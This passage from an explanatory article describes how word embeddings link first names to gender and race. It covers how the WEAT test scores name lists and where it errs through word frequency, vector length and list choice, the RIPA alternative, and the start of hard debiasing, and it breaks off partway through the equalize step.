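# Whether Debiasing Word Embeddings Removes Gender and Racial Associations from Names or Hides Them from Standard Tests

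## How word embeddings link names to gender and race

A word embedding represents each word in a vocabulary as a vector, or list of numbers. A program learns these numbers from the words that appear nearby in a large body of text. During the 2010s, word embeddings were the standard input to language software, from web search to programs that read résumés. First names also have vectors, which partly reflect how people write about those who have the names. In widely used embeddings, women's names are closer to words about family than men's names are, and names common among African Americans are closer to unpleasant words than names common among European Americans are. Since 2016, researchers have published methods for removing these associations, but later experiments have found much of the same information in the altered vectors.

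### From neighbouring words to vectors

The idea goes back to the 1950s, when linguists such as Zellig Harris and J. R. Firth observed that words with similar meanings appear in similar contexts. Jurafsky and Martin's textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2025) illustrates this with *ongchoi*, a word borrowed from Cantonese. A reader who sees it near *garlic*, *rice* and *salty*, and has seen *spinach* and *chard* near the same words, will guess that ongchoi is a leafy green.

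A program can turn that guess into arithmetic by going through a corpus (a body of text) and counting the words that appear within, say, four words on either side of *cherry*. In a corpus of Wikipedia text, it counts *pie* 442 times, *data* 8 times and *computer* twice, so the vector for *cherry* on those three counts is (442, 8, 2). The vector for *digital* is (5, 1683, 1670) and the one for *information* is (5, 3982, 3325). Each vector can be pictured as an arrow in three-dimensional space, and words with similar neighbours have arrows that point in similar directions.

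To compare two vectors, one multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the results. This sum is their inner product. It is large when both vectors have large entries in the same places, but it also grows with the length of the vectors, and frequent words have long ones. Dividing by the two lengths takes that effect away and leaves the cosine of the angle between the arrows:

$$\cos(v,w)=\frac{v\cdot w}{\|v\|\,\|w\|}$$

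The cosine is 1 for arrows that point the same way, 0 for arrows at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. With the counts above, *information* has a cosine of 0.996 with *digital* and 0.018 with *cherry*. Researchers call this number cosine similarity and use it to measure how related two words are. Many first rescale every vector to length 1, which makes the inner product equal to the cosine.

Vectors of raw counts have one entry for every word in the vocabulary, and most entries are zero. In 2013, Tomas Mikolov and colleagues released word2vec, a program that learns much shorter vectors, often of 300 numbers. Its skip-gram method, introduced in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (2013), trains the vectors to predict the words within a certain range before and after a given word. Predicting a neighbour from the whole vocabulary takes a lot of computation because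 the work grows with the number of words, which *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (2013) put at 100,000 to 10 million. The usual version therefore trains the vectors on an easier task, telling real neighbours from words drawn at random.

Each word has a vector $w$ for its role as the given word and a second vector $c$ for its role as a neighbour. The program estimates the probability that a pair is real as

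$$\sigma(c\cdot w)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-c\cdot w}}$$

It starts from random vectors and corrects them after every example. When it meets a real pair, such as *apricot* beside *jam*, it moves the vector for *apricot* a little towards the neighbour vector for *jam*:

$$w\leftarrow w+\eta\,\bigl[1-\sigma(c\cdot w)\bigr]\,c$$

Here $\eta$ is a small step size. For a random pair, such as *apricot* and *Tolstoy*, the program subtracts a small multiple of $c$ instead.

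Names that appear near the same words develop similar vectors, as *An Analysis on the Learning Rules of the Skip-Gram Model* (2020) describes for words in general. Suppose that *John* often appears near *baseball* and *Mary* often appears near *husband*. Each occurrence moves the name's vector towards that of its neighbour, and after millions of sentences the two names' vectors point in noticeably different directions, even though no one has labelled *John* as a man's name. *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016) cites research that found a similar pattern in Wikipedia, where *husband* appeared significantly more often in articles about women and *baseball* more often in articles about men.

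A name can also end up close to a word that it seldom or never appears beside, because it is enough for both to appear near the same other words. The phrase *male nurse* is several times more frequent than *female nurse*, presumably because writers mention a nurse's sex when it surprises them. A simple count of pairs would therefore associate *nurse* with *male*. Yet *nurse* lies closer to *female* in the embedding that Bolukbasi and colleagues studied, which word2vec had learned from Google News articles. This kind of association comes from many small overlaps in the surrounding words, and no single phrase accounts for it.

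GloVe is the other embedding that appears constantly in this literature. It uses counts from the whole corpus, while word2vec makes one prediction at a time, but both learn from which words appear near each other. Bolukbasi and colleagues ranked occupations from most female to most male in a GloVe embedding of web text and a word2vec embedding of Google News, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.81. This suggests that the pattern comes from the text, since the two programs and the two corpora had little else in common.

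Both kinds of embedding are static, so *John* has the same vector whether the sentence is about an apostle or an engineer. Current language models compute a new vector each time a word appears, based on the rest of the sentence. Static embeddings are still taught, and the August 2026 release of *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) has a chapter on embeddings in its volume on large language models. A fixed table of vectors is far easier to examine than a model whose vectors change with every sentence, which helps explain why so much of the work on debiasing began with static embeddings.

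### Why researchers test with names

Psychologists used first names as signals of race well before anyone used them to test word embeddings. *Measuring Individual Differences in Implicit Cognition* (Greenwald, McGhee and Schwartz, 1998) introduced the Implicit Association Test, in which people sort words as fast as they can with two keys. In one round, White names and pleasant words share one key, while Black names and unpleasant words share the other. In another round, the names switch keys. If someone is consistently faster in one round, researchers take that as a sign that the person more strongly links the categories that share a key in that round.

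In one of the 1998 experiments, 26 White students at the University of Washington sorted White names such as Brandon, Ian and Betsy, and Black names such as Darnell, Malik and Latisha. They responded 179 milliseconds faster on average when White names shared a key with pleasant words. On a questionnaire, 19 of the 26 had rated the two groups equally or favoured Black people, but 18 of them still showed a preference for White on the test. Greenwald and colleagues noted that familiarity might explain the result, since the students may have known the Black names less well and people tend to like what is familiar. Psychologists still disagree about what the test measures. It has also been used outside the United States. In *Implicit and explicit ethnic biases in multicultural primary care*, 82.6% of trainee general practitioners linked French-language first names with positive words more readily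 than North African ones.

Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, repeated the psychologists' comparisons on GloVe vectors, using the same word lists but measuring cosine similarity instead of reaction time. Their Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) compares how close two sets of words, such as two lists of names, are to two sets of attribute words. They reproduced every association they tested, including those between European American names and pleasant words and between women's names and family.

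Names suit this purpose partly because they signal a group without stating it. A résumé, for example, rarely gives the applicant's race, but it always has a name. Caliskan and colleagues took some of their lists of names from a field experiment by Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan, who answered 1,300 job advertisements with nearly 5,000 résumés that were identical except for the name. Applicants with European American names were 50% more likely to be offered an interview.

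There is also a technical reason why names provide most of the evidence for race but are only one of several sources for gender. English has many pairs of words that differ in gender and little else, such as *she* and *he*, *mother* and *father*, and *daughter* and *son*. It has no comparable set of pairs for race. *Black* and *white* are also colours, and a static embedding merges all the senses of a word into one vector. Caliskan and colleagues remark that an algebraic formulation may not be possible for every type of bias. Comparing lists of names does not require one.

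Bolukbasi and colleagues measured how well a pair of names can stand in for gender. They asked crowd workers for words that are female or male by definition, such as *waitress*, and for words that are female or male by stereotype, such as *sewing* and *football*. They then sorted each word by whether it lay closer to *Mary* or to *John*. This method classified 87% of the stereotyped words correctly, almost as many as *she* and *he* did (89%). For words gendered by definition, it was right only 75% of the time, compared with 92% for the pronouns, and was the least accurate of the ten pairs they tried.

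A first name indicates a person's gender or race only statistically. Researchers compile name lists by choosing names whose bearers mostly belong to one group, or are judged to by a panel. Greenwald and colleagues relied on students' judgements of whether each name was more likely to belong to a Black or a White American. Their African American list includes Jerome, Theo and Yvette, which many people of other races also have. Embeddings reflect how mixed a name's bearers are. Caliskan and colleagues took 50 names that Americans give to both girls and boys, such as Kelly, Jamie and Leslie, and compared how close each name's vector was to female words with the share of its bearers who were women in 1990 census data. They found a correlation of 0.84.

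That result complicates any plan to debias the vectors, because the link between *Leslie* and female words partly reflects who is actually called Leslie. A link between *Leslie* and *homemaker* is not that kind of record, but training produces both links from the same text by the same method. Names also carry more than one signal. *What are the biases in my word embedding?* (2018) describes a program that automatically generates association tests from a list of US Social Security Administration names. The tests found associations with race, gender, religion and age. A difference in associations between two name lists may therefore partly reflect the age or religion of the typical bearer, even if a researcher chose the lists with only race in mind.

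### What it would mean for the bias to be gone

Bolukbasi and colleagues give a hypothetical example of how gender associations in a word embedding could affect search results. Someone searches for a computer science PhD student at Carnegie Mellon University, whose directory holds 127 student pages that differ only in the names. An embedding helps the search engine because it relates *graduate research assistant* to *PhD student*, but it also places computing terms closer to men's names than to women's. If the engine scores each page by adding up the similarities between its words and the query, the text that John's and Mary's pages share adds the same amount to both scores, and the difference in names ranks John's page above Mary's.

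A real search engine uses many other signals, which would usually outweigh so small a difference. The difference would matter when candidates are otherwise nearly tied, which is fairly common among job applications. Jurafsky and Martin call this kind of outcome an allocational harm, in which a system distributes jobs or credit unfairly. They distinguish it from representational harm, in which a system demeans or ignores a group, whether or not anyone loses a job as a result. Their example of representational harm is the closeness of African American names to unpleasant words.

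An engineer can alter the vectors with a method such as hard debiasing, introduced in 2016, which removes a gender direction from neutral words. Whether this removes the bias involves three separate questions, about how close the vectors are to one another, what can be predicted from them, and how they affect decisions.

WEAT measures closeness, meaning whether the names of one group still lie nearer to stereotyped words than the names of another. Prediction tests measure whether a program can still work out the gender or race associated with a name or an occupation from its vector alone. Researchers train a classifier, a program that assigns items to categories, on some of the words and test it on the rest. Decision tests measure whether a system that uses the vectors ranks, rejects or describes people differently according to their group. These tests require running the system, for example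 by swapping Mary for John and comparing the results.

An embedding can pass a standard test for gender bias and still separate women's names from men's. Imagine vectors of only two numbers, the first running from family to career and the second from dance to football. If an engineer sets the first number to zero for every name, women's and men's names become equally close to *career*, and a test that uses career and family words finds nothing. The second number may still separate the names by gender almost perfectly, and a classifier would quickly learn to use it. Whether this causes harm depends on the program that uses the vectors. A hiring tool trained on past decisions could use the second number as a stand-in for gender, while the number would be irrelevant to a spelling checker. The hiring tool could also disadvantage women without using names at all, if its training records favour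 men and a résumé mentions a women's college.

Researchers disagree about whether closeness, prediction or decisions matter most. In *Language necessarily contains human biases*, a Princeton CITP blog post about the WEAT research, Arvind Narayanan argued that "bias is meaning" and that debiasing a model therefore damages what it has learned about language. He would leave the vectors alone and control how, or whether, a system acts on them, so on his view the decisions are what need checking. Hal Daumé III, a researcher in language processing, objected in the comments that a correlation between *doctor* and men is not part of what the word *doctor* means. If he is right, an engineer could in principle remove the correlation from the vectors without losing the meaning, and it is worth asking whether any method has done so. The following sections treat the three separately because a method can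 succeed on one and fail on the others.

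## How the standard test scores a list of names, and where it errs

Most studies of closeness rely on WEAT, which Caliskan and colleagues published in *Science* in April 2017. It summarizes its comparison of two name lists with an effect size, *d*, and a p-value. Papers on debiasing often report *d* before and after a method alters the vectors, and treat a fall towards zero as success. How reliably that fall indicates success depends on what besides stereotypes in the text can change the score.

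### From cosines to one number

Take a list *X* of women's names, an equally long list *Y* of men's names, a list *A* of family words and a list *B* of career words. For each name *w*, the test averages the cosine similarities with the family words and subtracts the average for the career words:

$$s(w,A,B)=\operatorname*{mean}_{a\in A}\cos(w,a)-\operatorname*{mean}_{b\in B}\cos(w,b)$$

This difference is the name's association. A positive value means that the name lies closer to the family words on average, and a negative value means that it lies closer to the career words. The test statistic, *S*, is the total for the women's names minus the total for the men's names. With *n* names on each list, numbered $x_1$ to $x_n$ and $y_1$ to $y_n$, it is

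$$S=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl[\,s(x_i,A,B)-s(y_i,A,B)\,\bigr]$$

The statistic grows as the lists get longer. The effect size avoids this by taking the difference between the two groups' mean associations and dividing it by the standard deviation across all the names:

$$d=\frac{m_X-m_Y}{\mathrm{SD}}$$

Here $m_X$ is the mean association of the women's names, $m_Y$ is that of the men's names, and SD is the standard deviation.

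Four invented vectors of three numbers are enough to follow the calculation:

| Word | Vector |
|---|---|
| Amy | (0.5, 0.5, 0.707) |
| John | (−0.5, −0.5, 0.707) |
| family | (0.4, 0.3, 0.866) |
| career | (−0.4, −0.3, 0.866) |

Each vector has length 1, so the cosine is the inner product. For *Amy* and *family* it is 0.20 + 0.15 + 0.61 = 0.96, and for *Amy* and *career* it is −0.20 − 0.15 + 0.61 = 0.26. Subtracting the second from the first gives Amy an association of +0.70. John's is −0.70, because his cosine is 0.26 with *family* and 0.96 with *career*. The third number in each vector adds 0.61 to every cosine, so it cancels in the subtraction.

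The gap between the two names is 1.40. The standard deviation of +0.70 and −0.70 is 0.70, and dividing the gap by it gives a *d* of 2. This standard deviation comes from the population formula, which averages the squared deviations over all the names. The sample formula divides their sum by one less than the number of names, which gives a *d* of 1.41. Programs that use different formulas can therefore report different scores for the same vectors, although the difference is small for lists of realistic length.

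With the population formula and lists of equal length, *d* always lies between −2 and 2. The spread across all the names includes the gap between the two groups' averages, so the standard deviation is always at least half that gap. It is exactly half when every name within a group has the same association, as must happen when each group has only one name. Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst point out in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* (2019) that one-word lists always score 2 or −2. If Amy and John had associations of +0.001 and −0.001, *d* would still be 2.

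Longer lists make the score more informative. Suppose we add Lisa, with an association of +0.10, to Amy's group and Paul, with −0.10, to John's. The group means are now +0.40 and −0.40, the standard deviation across the four names is 0.50, and *d* falls to 1.6. The square of *d*/2 is the share of the variation among the names that group membership accounts for, which is 64% here.

The p-value comes from a permutation test, which pools the names, divides them into two equal groups in every possible way and recalculates the test statistic for each division. The p-value is the proportion of divisions that give a larger statistic than the original grouping. Four names allow only 6 divisions, while sixteen allow 12,870. A tiny p-value means that hardly any other division of the same names would separate them as well. The attribute words stay fixed throughout, so the p-value doesn't show whether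 other family or career words would have produced the same result.

### The results for names

Caliskan and colleagues took the gender lists from an online version of the Implicit Association Test. The men's names were John, Paul, Mike, Kevin, Steve, Greg, Jeff and Bill, and the women's names were Amy, Joan, Lisa, Sarah, Diana, Kate, Ann and Donna. The career words were *executive*, *management*, *professional*, *corporation*, *salary*, *office*, *business* and *career*. The family words were *home*, *parents*, *children*, *family*, *cousins*, *marriage*, *wedding* and *relatives*.

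For race, they used the names from the 1998 psychology experiment and, separately, those from the résumé experiment, which include Emily, Greg, Lakisha and Jamal. The attribute lists had 25 pleasant words, such as *freedom*, *love* and *peace*, and 25 unpleasant ones, such as *divorce*, *jail* and *cancer*. They repeated the résumé test with a later, shorter set of eight words on each side. The p-values that Caliskan and colleagues report are rounded up:

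| Names compared | Attribute words | Names per list | Words per list | d | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European American and African American, 1998 experiment | pleasant and unpleasant | 32 | 25 | 1.41 | 10⁻⁸ |
| European American and African American, résumé experiment | pleasant and unpleasant | 16 | 25 | 1.50 | 10⁻⁴ |
| European American and African American, résumé experiment | pleasant and unpleasant, short lists | 16 | 8 | 1.28 | 10⁻³ |
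| Men's and women's | career and family | 8 | 8 | 1.81 | 10⁻³ |

These are high scores. By the population formula, gender accounts for about four-fifths of the variation among the sixteen names in the career and family test, and race for about half of it among the 64 names from the 1998 experiment. Those two groups of names differed about as clearly as flowers and insects, which scored 1.50 with the same pleasant and unpleasant words. Caliskan and colleagues also found large, statistically significant effects when they ran the tests on word2vec vectors learned from Google News.

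WEAT scores are not comparable with those of the human experiments, although both are called *d*. In the human test, *d* describes differences in people's reaction times, while in WEAT it describes how consistently the names in two lists differ. Caliskan and colleagues caution that WEAT's "subjects" are words. The gender test gave 0.72 for some 39,000 people and 1.81 for the vectors, but this does not mean that the vectors are more than twice as biased as the people.

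A positive score for race also does not show whether either group's names are closer to pleasant or unpleasant words, because the test only compares the groups with each other. If European American names had a mean association of +0.10 with pleasant words and African American names had one of +0.04, both groups would be closer to the pleasant words than to the unpleasant ones, but *d* could still be high.

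### Rare names and unpleasant words

Caliskan and colleagues deleted some African American names because they were too rare in the web text used to train the GloVe vectors, then deleted the same number of European American names at random. This kept the lists equally long but did not make the remaining names equally common. Embeddings tend to place words of similar frequency near each other, and people use positive words more often than negative ones. A rare name can therefore end up closer to unpleasant words even if nobody writes anything unpleasant about the people who have it.

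In *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict anti-Black Bias Across Regions*, van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues (2022) tested whether WEAT scores reflect real hostility. They calculated a score for each of 214 US metropolitan areas from 1.12 billion tweets, using the names and attribute words of Caliskan and colleagues. Most areas had too few tweets to train good vectors from scratch, so the researchers trained a word2vec model on tweets from all the areas, then continued training it separately on 500,000 tweets from each area. They did this five times for each area and averaged the scores.

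They compared the scores with five measures of racial animus and segregation. The table gives the standardised coefficient for each measure, first on its own, then after adjusting for the share of residents who are Black, and finally after adjusting for the share of Black names among all the listed names that appeared in the area's tweets:

| Measure | No adjustment | Black share of residents | Black share of names |
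|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit bias (Implicit Association Test) | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Explicit bias (self-reported) | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| Racial resentment | −0.19 | −0.09 | −0.05 |
| Opposition to affirmative action | −0.23 | −0.12 | −0.08 |
| Residential segregation | −0.19 | −0.12 | −0.12 |

All five correlations in the first column are statistically significant, and they remained so when the researchers adjusted for poverty, education, population and region. None of the correlations in the last column is significant. Black names are more common where more Black people live, and WEAT gave higher anti-Black scores where those names were rare. Van Loon and colleagues conclude that the score was a noisy measure of how rare the names were.

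The coefficient for implicit bias shrank by about three-quarters, from 0.23 to 0.06, but the one for segregation shrank only from −0.19 to −0.12, so name frequency may not explain all of the relationship. The negative coefficients also matter because areas where surveys found more racial resentment had lower anti-Black scores, so anyone who used WEAT to find the least prejudiced places would have been misled.

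This does not show that frequency produced the original result for race, because Van Loon and colleagues compared areas with one another, while Caliskan and colleagues compared two groups of names within a single embedding. The same mechanism could have raised the original scores, which ranged from 1.28 to 1.50, but nobody can tell by how much without matching the names for frequency.

Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues (2023) ran a cleaner experiment on gender in *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics*. They shuffled every word of the English Wikipedia at random. Each word kept its frequency but lost its context, so a sound measure should have found no gender bias. They trained vectors on five shuffled versions and scored about 222,000 words by the difference between their average cosine similarity to female words and to male words, as WEAT does. Common words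 still scored as male with both skip-gram and GloVe, and the effect was large for words that occurred more than about 10,000 times. With GloVe, rare words scored as female.

The likely reason is that *he* occurs 11.8 million times in that corpus and *she* only 3.5 million times. The vectors partly encode frequency, so common words resemble *he* and related words. Valentini and colleagues tried an alternative score based directly on counts, the logarithm of how much more often a word occurs near female words than near male ones. This score did not clearly depend on frequency, though it leaned slightly towards male throughout. However, count-based scores miss associations between words that share neighbours but seldom appear together.

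Word frequency can even reverse the direction of a score. In *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings* (2022), Valentini, Sosa and colleagues randomly removed sentences containing *he* from Wikipedia until its count fell from roughly 12 million to about 10,000, while leaving the frequency of *she* almost unchanged. In GloVe vectors trained on the reduced text, *war* and *battle* could appear more female than *hostess*, and *lioness* could appear more male than *wrestler*. They found similar shifts when they varied the frequency of *european* relative to *african*. Word frequencies seldom differ that much between real corpora, but the frequency of names and pronouns does vary, for example between sports reports and romance novels.

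### Vector length and the RIPA score

Ethayarajh and colleagues traced part of the problem to the use of cosine similarity. Their proof starts from the fact that skip-gram and GloVe vectors approximately reproduce a table of how often words appear near each other. They call a word unbiased with respect to a pair, such as *male* and *female*, if its table entries for the two words are equal. If the vectors reproduce the table perfectly and each word's neighbour vector is a scaled copy of its main vector, an unbiased word has the same inner product with *male* as with *female*.

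The cosine divides each of these inner products by the length of the attribute word's vector, and that length depends on how common the word is. Equal inner products therefore give equal cosines only if the two attribute words are equally common. Suppose a name with a vector of length 1 has an inner product of 0.6 with both *pleasant* and *unpleasant*, whose vectors have lengths 2 and 3. The cosines are 0.3 and 0.2, so this neutral name gets an association of +0.1.

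If the error were +0.1 for every name, it would cancel when the test subtracts one group from the other. It doesn't fully cancel if the groups differ in how strongly they relate to the attribute words overall. For example, a second neutral name with inner products of 0.3 would have an association of +0.05, so WEAT would show a difference between two names that are both unbiased by definition.

Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that WEAT can give unbiased words a nonzero score, which is narrower than their conclusion that it systematically overestimates bias. Unequal vector lengths can also hide a real association. For example, a name may have an inner product of 0.4 with the shorter vector and 0.6 with the longer one but a cosine of 0.2 with both, so its measured association is zero. The paper suggests that gender tests mostly avoid the problem because pairs such as *man* and *woman* are about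 equally common, and that lists such as pleasant and unpleasant words are more susceptible. But even gendered pairs can differ greatly in frequency, as the Wikipedia counts for *he* and *she* show.

The paper also shows that a careless or dishonest tester could easily get a chosen result from one-word lists. *Door* is more male than *curtain* when the attributes are *masculine* and *feminine*, but more female when they are *man* and *woman*. In both tests *d* is 2, the maximum score. For *dog* and *cat*, a test statistic of 0.001 was enough to reach that maximum. The paper describes such results as highly significant because their p-value is 0, but two words can be divided into two groups in only two ways, so the p-value can only be 0 or 0.5. Published name tests use at least eight names per list and are much harder to manipulate, though testers can still choose the words.

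As a replacement, Ethayarajh and colleagues proposed the relational inner product association, or RIPA. It starts from the vector that runs from one attribute word to the other, scales that vector to length 1, and takes its inner product with the word under test:

$$\mathrm{RIPA}(w)=w\cdot\frac{x-y}{\|x-y\|}$$

In the toy example, *family* minus *career* is (0.8, 0.6, 0), which already has length 1. Amy scores 0.40 + 0.30 = 0.70 and John scores −0.70. These match their WEAT associations because all the toy vectors are equally long; the two measures differ when the vectors have different lengths. The neutral name with an inner product of 0.6 on both sides has a RIPA of zero. When several pairs define the association, the method uses the main direction that their differences share.

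For skip-gram vectors, RIPA also has a meaning outside the embedding. Under the assumptions of the proof, it is proportional to

$$\log\frac{p(w\mid x)}{p(w\mid y)}$$

which compares how likely *w* is to appear near *x* with how likely it is to appear near *y*. A researcher can calculate this ratio from the text and see whether training has strengthened the association. In vectors trained on Wikipedia, Ethayarajh and colleagues found that 200 randomly chosen neutral words were on average no more gendered than in the text. For 68 stereotyped words, such as *doctor* and *nurse*, the average strength of the association rose from 0.25 to 0.45. *Nurse* went from 0.19 to 1.05 in the female direction. They attribute the increase to the many neighbouring words that such a word shares with gendered ones.

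RIPA has no p-value. Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that one cannot be computed from the vectors alone, because the reliability of an association depends on how often the words occurred together, and an embedding does not record that.

### Which words go on the lists

RIPA was also supposed to depend less on the words that define it. Ethayarajh and colleagues argued that replacing *man* and *woman* with *king* and *queen* would hardly matter if the difference between the two vectors was roughly the same for each pair. Zhang, Sneyd and Stevenson (2020), in *Robustness and Reliability of Gender Bias Assessment in Word Embeddings*, tested this on word2vec vectors from Google News. They scored 320 professions with each of the ten gendered pairs that Bolukbasi and colleagues had used, and checked whether the same professions came out as female or male with every pair.

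Agreement among the ten word pairs on each profession's direction, measured by Fleiss' kappa (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance), was 0.45 for the WEAT association and 0.42 for RIPA. Only about a quarter of the professions kept the same direction with all ten pairs. RIPA scored *surgeon* as male with *she* and *he*, but as female with *woman* and *man*. Some of these reversals involve words that score close to zero, where a tiny change alters the sign. Yet about two-thirds of the switches from one pair to another moved a profession's score by more than a standard deviation, measured across some 48,000 common words.

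The WEAT association also varied with the form of a word. When measured with *she* and *he*, *surgeon* came out as male and *surgeons* as female. Zhang and colleagues compared single pairs. The name tests average over eight words a side, which should reduce much of this variation but cannot correct an error that all the words share.

The same measures also missed gender in words that plainly carry it. Zhang and colleagues tested them on 26 animal names, such as *hen* and *rooster*, and on 58 words for traits that a 1974 psychological inventory classed as masculine or feminine. Average agreement with the expected gender ranged from 0.17 to 0.42, again on a scale where 0 is chance. A measure based on each word's nearest neighbours classified *bull* as female and *compassionate* as male when it used the pair *woman* and *man*. Usage may have changed since 1974, which could explain some errors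 on the traits but not the one on *bull*.

The choice of words has received less scrutiny than the formulas. Antoniak and Mimno (2021), in *Bad Seeds*, collected 178 word lists from 18 highly cited papers on measuring bias and found that 7 of the papers reused lists from earlier work. A list can measure something other than its label. For example, the unpleasant words in the race test include *cancer*, *jail* and *poverty*. If a newspaper often reports on poverty in Black neighbourhoods, Black names may move closer to those words for reasons other than dislike. Whether that counts as bias depends on what the researcher set out to measure, but the score is the same either way.

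Antoniak and Mimno also asked whether book reviews portray women more negatively in one genre than in another. They compared six published lists of female words with a set of unpleasant words. The six lists gave similar results in reviews of romance novels, but the results varied widely in reviews of history and biography, so the answer depended on which list a researcher used.

A more basic problem is that some name lists for race barely separate the groups. Antoniak and Mimno measured how well pairs of word lists separate by ranking the whole vocabulary along the direction between the two lists and comparing the lists' average ranks, on a scale from 0 to 1. Career and family words scored 0.93, but one published pair of Black and White surname lists, based on census data, scored 0.05. Both lists included *Harris* and *Robinson*. A bias test using these lists would probably find little, whatever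 the embedding contained. First names such as Lakisha and Emily distinguish the groups better.

WEAT did well on other checks. In *Assessing the Reliability of Word Embedding Gender Bias Measures*, Du, Fang and Nguyen (2021) trained each embedding 32 times from different random starting points. Most words' scores were acceptably stable, although very unstable scores were about ten times as common in the full vocabulary as among frequent words. Words within Caliskan and colleagues' lists, such as the eight career words, also gave consistent results. Different formulas, however, agreed less well. The WEAT association, RIPA and the nearest-neighbour measure correlated at 0.84 to 0.92 across words, but their scores for most individual words were not consistent with one another. Du and colleagues suggest that the formulas may capture different aspects of gender bias.

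### Short lists

Eight names per list is a small sample. Dividing sixteen names at random typically gives a *d* of about 0.5 in either direction, which psychologists conventionally call a medium effect. With 64 names, the typical value is about 0.25. The permutation test takes sample size into account, so with eight names per list, *d* has to reach roughly 0.85 before the p-value drops below 0.05. The original scores are far above that, but a score of 0.6 after debiasing would be hard to interpret, since it could be noise or a substantial association that the test is too small to confirm.

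Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak (2023), in *A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation*, make a stronger criticism. They simulated cosines for two groups of eight words with no real difference between them, and picked an example where *d* was 1.27. They report that about 38% of 10,000 further simulations gave a score at least as extreme. That figure looks much too high, because a *d* of that size should occur in fewer than 1% of simulations if sixteen independent associations come from the same normal distribution, as in their set-up.

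Their other objection, that WEAT can make a small difference look large, is sound. WEAT averages the cosines for each name before it calculates the standard deviation, and these averages vary less than the individual cosines. In their example, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the groups' cosines with one attribute list ran from 0.005 to 0.061, and for the other list it included zero. Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak recommend analysing the individual cosines and adding neutral words for comparison, such as ordinary descriptions of people. When they did this with other published word lists, the differences were mostly small and the uncertainty was large.

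### False alarms and false reassurance

In the race tests, false alarms are most likely to come from the rarity of African American names, which pushes the score in the same direction as prejudice would. Attribute words of unequal frequency can also cause them, as can lists with words such as *cancer* and *poverty*. Another kind of false alarm can arise after debiasing, because *d* is a ratio and stays the same even if every association shrinks to a thousandth of its size. The four names in the longer toy example would still score 1.6, although hardly any difference would remain for a search engine or a hiring program to act on. Reporting the associations alongside *d* guards against this mistake.

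Researchers can wrongly conclude that an association is absent if their name lists overlap or are badly chosen, if their pair of gendered words happens to miss a stereotype, or if they treat a non-significant result on sixteen names as proof that nothing is there. Unequal frequencies can also cancel a real association or create a spurious one. In the Twitter data, they gave lower scores to areas with more racial resentment. Averages can hide opposite effects. If the women's names on a list moved towards pleasant words and the men's names moved away from them, the group mean might not change.

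For someone judging a debiased embedding, a falsely low score is a greater danger than a falsely high one. A researcher who suspects a false alarm can match the names for frequency, substitute other words or go back to counts from the text, but a low score gives the researcher nothing specific to investigate. The score covers only the names and attribute words on the lists, and a debiasing method may have been designed around those words or closely related ones. The career and family test has sixteen names and sixteen attribute words, while the GloVe embedding that Caliskan and colleagues used has vectors for 2.2 million words.

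## Removing a gender direction from the vectors

Hard debiasing, which Bolukbasi and colleagues introduced in 2016, treats gender as a direction in the embedding and removes that direction from every word that should be neutral. It needs pairs of words that define the direction, a list of gendered words that should keep it, and pairs of words to make symmetrical about it. Mary and John help define the direction, but few other names appear on the lists, so the method treats almost every name in the vocabulary as neutral and changes its vector.

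### From ten pairs to one direction

The simplest gender direction is the difference between the vectors for *she* and *he*. A single pair can be unreliable, however, because many words have other uses. For example, *man* also appears in *oh man* and *man the station*, so the difference between *woman* and *man* reflects more than gender. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore combined ten pairs: *she* and *he*, *her* and *his*, *herself* and *himself*, *woman* and *man*, *girl* and *boy*, *mother* and *father*, *daughter* and *son*, *gal* and *guy*, *female* and *male*, and *Mary* and *John*.

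For each pair, their program finds the midpoint between the two words and the two vectors that run from it to the words. It then uses principal component analysis to find the direction along which the resulting twenty vectors vary most. This direction, scaled to length 1, is the gender direction *g*. The article says at one point that the analysis used the ten differences between the words, but a comment in the source code of Responsibly, a Python toolkit that reimplements the method, points out that the original program works from the midpoints. The distinction matters because standard principal component analysis begins by subtracting the average. The average of the ten differences is roughly the gender direction, so subtracting it would discard the direction the method is meant to find.

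In Responsibly's *Demo*, which uses the full Google News embedding, *g* accounts for 61% of the variation among the twenty vectors and the next direction for 13%. The pairs are fairly consistent, but about 39% of the variation lies outside *g*. Some of it is chance, some comes from the words' second meanings, and the rest reflects associations specific to one pair.

The inner product of a word's vector with *g* gives the word a gender score, which is positive for female words and negative for male ones. To summarize the scores of a set *N* of neutral words, Bolukbasi and colleagues defined direct bias:

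$$\mathrm{DirectBias}_c=\frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{w\in N}\bigl|\cos(w,g)\bigr|^{c}$$

The exponent *c* sets how strict the measure is. At *c* = 0, any overlap with *g* counts in full, which might suit college admissions, where even a slight preference is unacceptable. At *c* = 1, the measure is the average cosine with *g*, ignoring sign. For 327 occupations it was 0.08. The same average for random pairs of 300-number vectors is about 0.05, so the occupations lean towards one gender or the other slightly more than chance would explain. A cosine of 0.08 means that the gender direction accounts for less than 1% of the squared length of a word's vector.

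### Neutralizing and equalizing

The neutralize step subtracts the projection on *g* from every neutral word and rescales what is left to length 1:

$$w'=\frac{w-(w\cdot g)\,g}{\|w-(w\cdot g)\,g\|}$$

*Nurse* then has a gender score of zero. But this step alone does not place *babysit* equally close to *grandmother* and *grandfather*, because those two words also differ in ways that *g* does not capture. The equalize step gives both words in a pair the same vector except along *g*. It takes their average, *μ*, and removes its gender part to get *ν* = *μ* − (*μ*·*g*)*g*. The two words then become

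$$\nu+\sqrt{1-\|\nu\|^2}\;g\qquad\text{and}\qquad \nu-\sqrt{1-\|\nu\|^2}\;g$$

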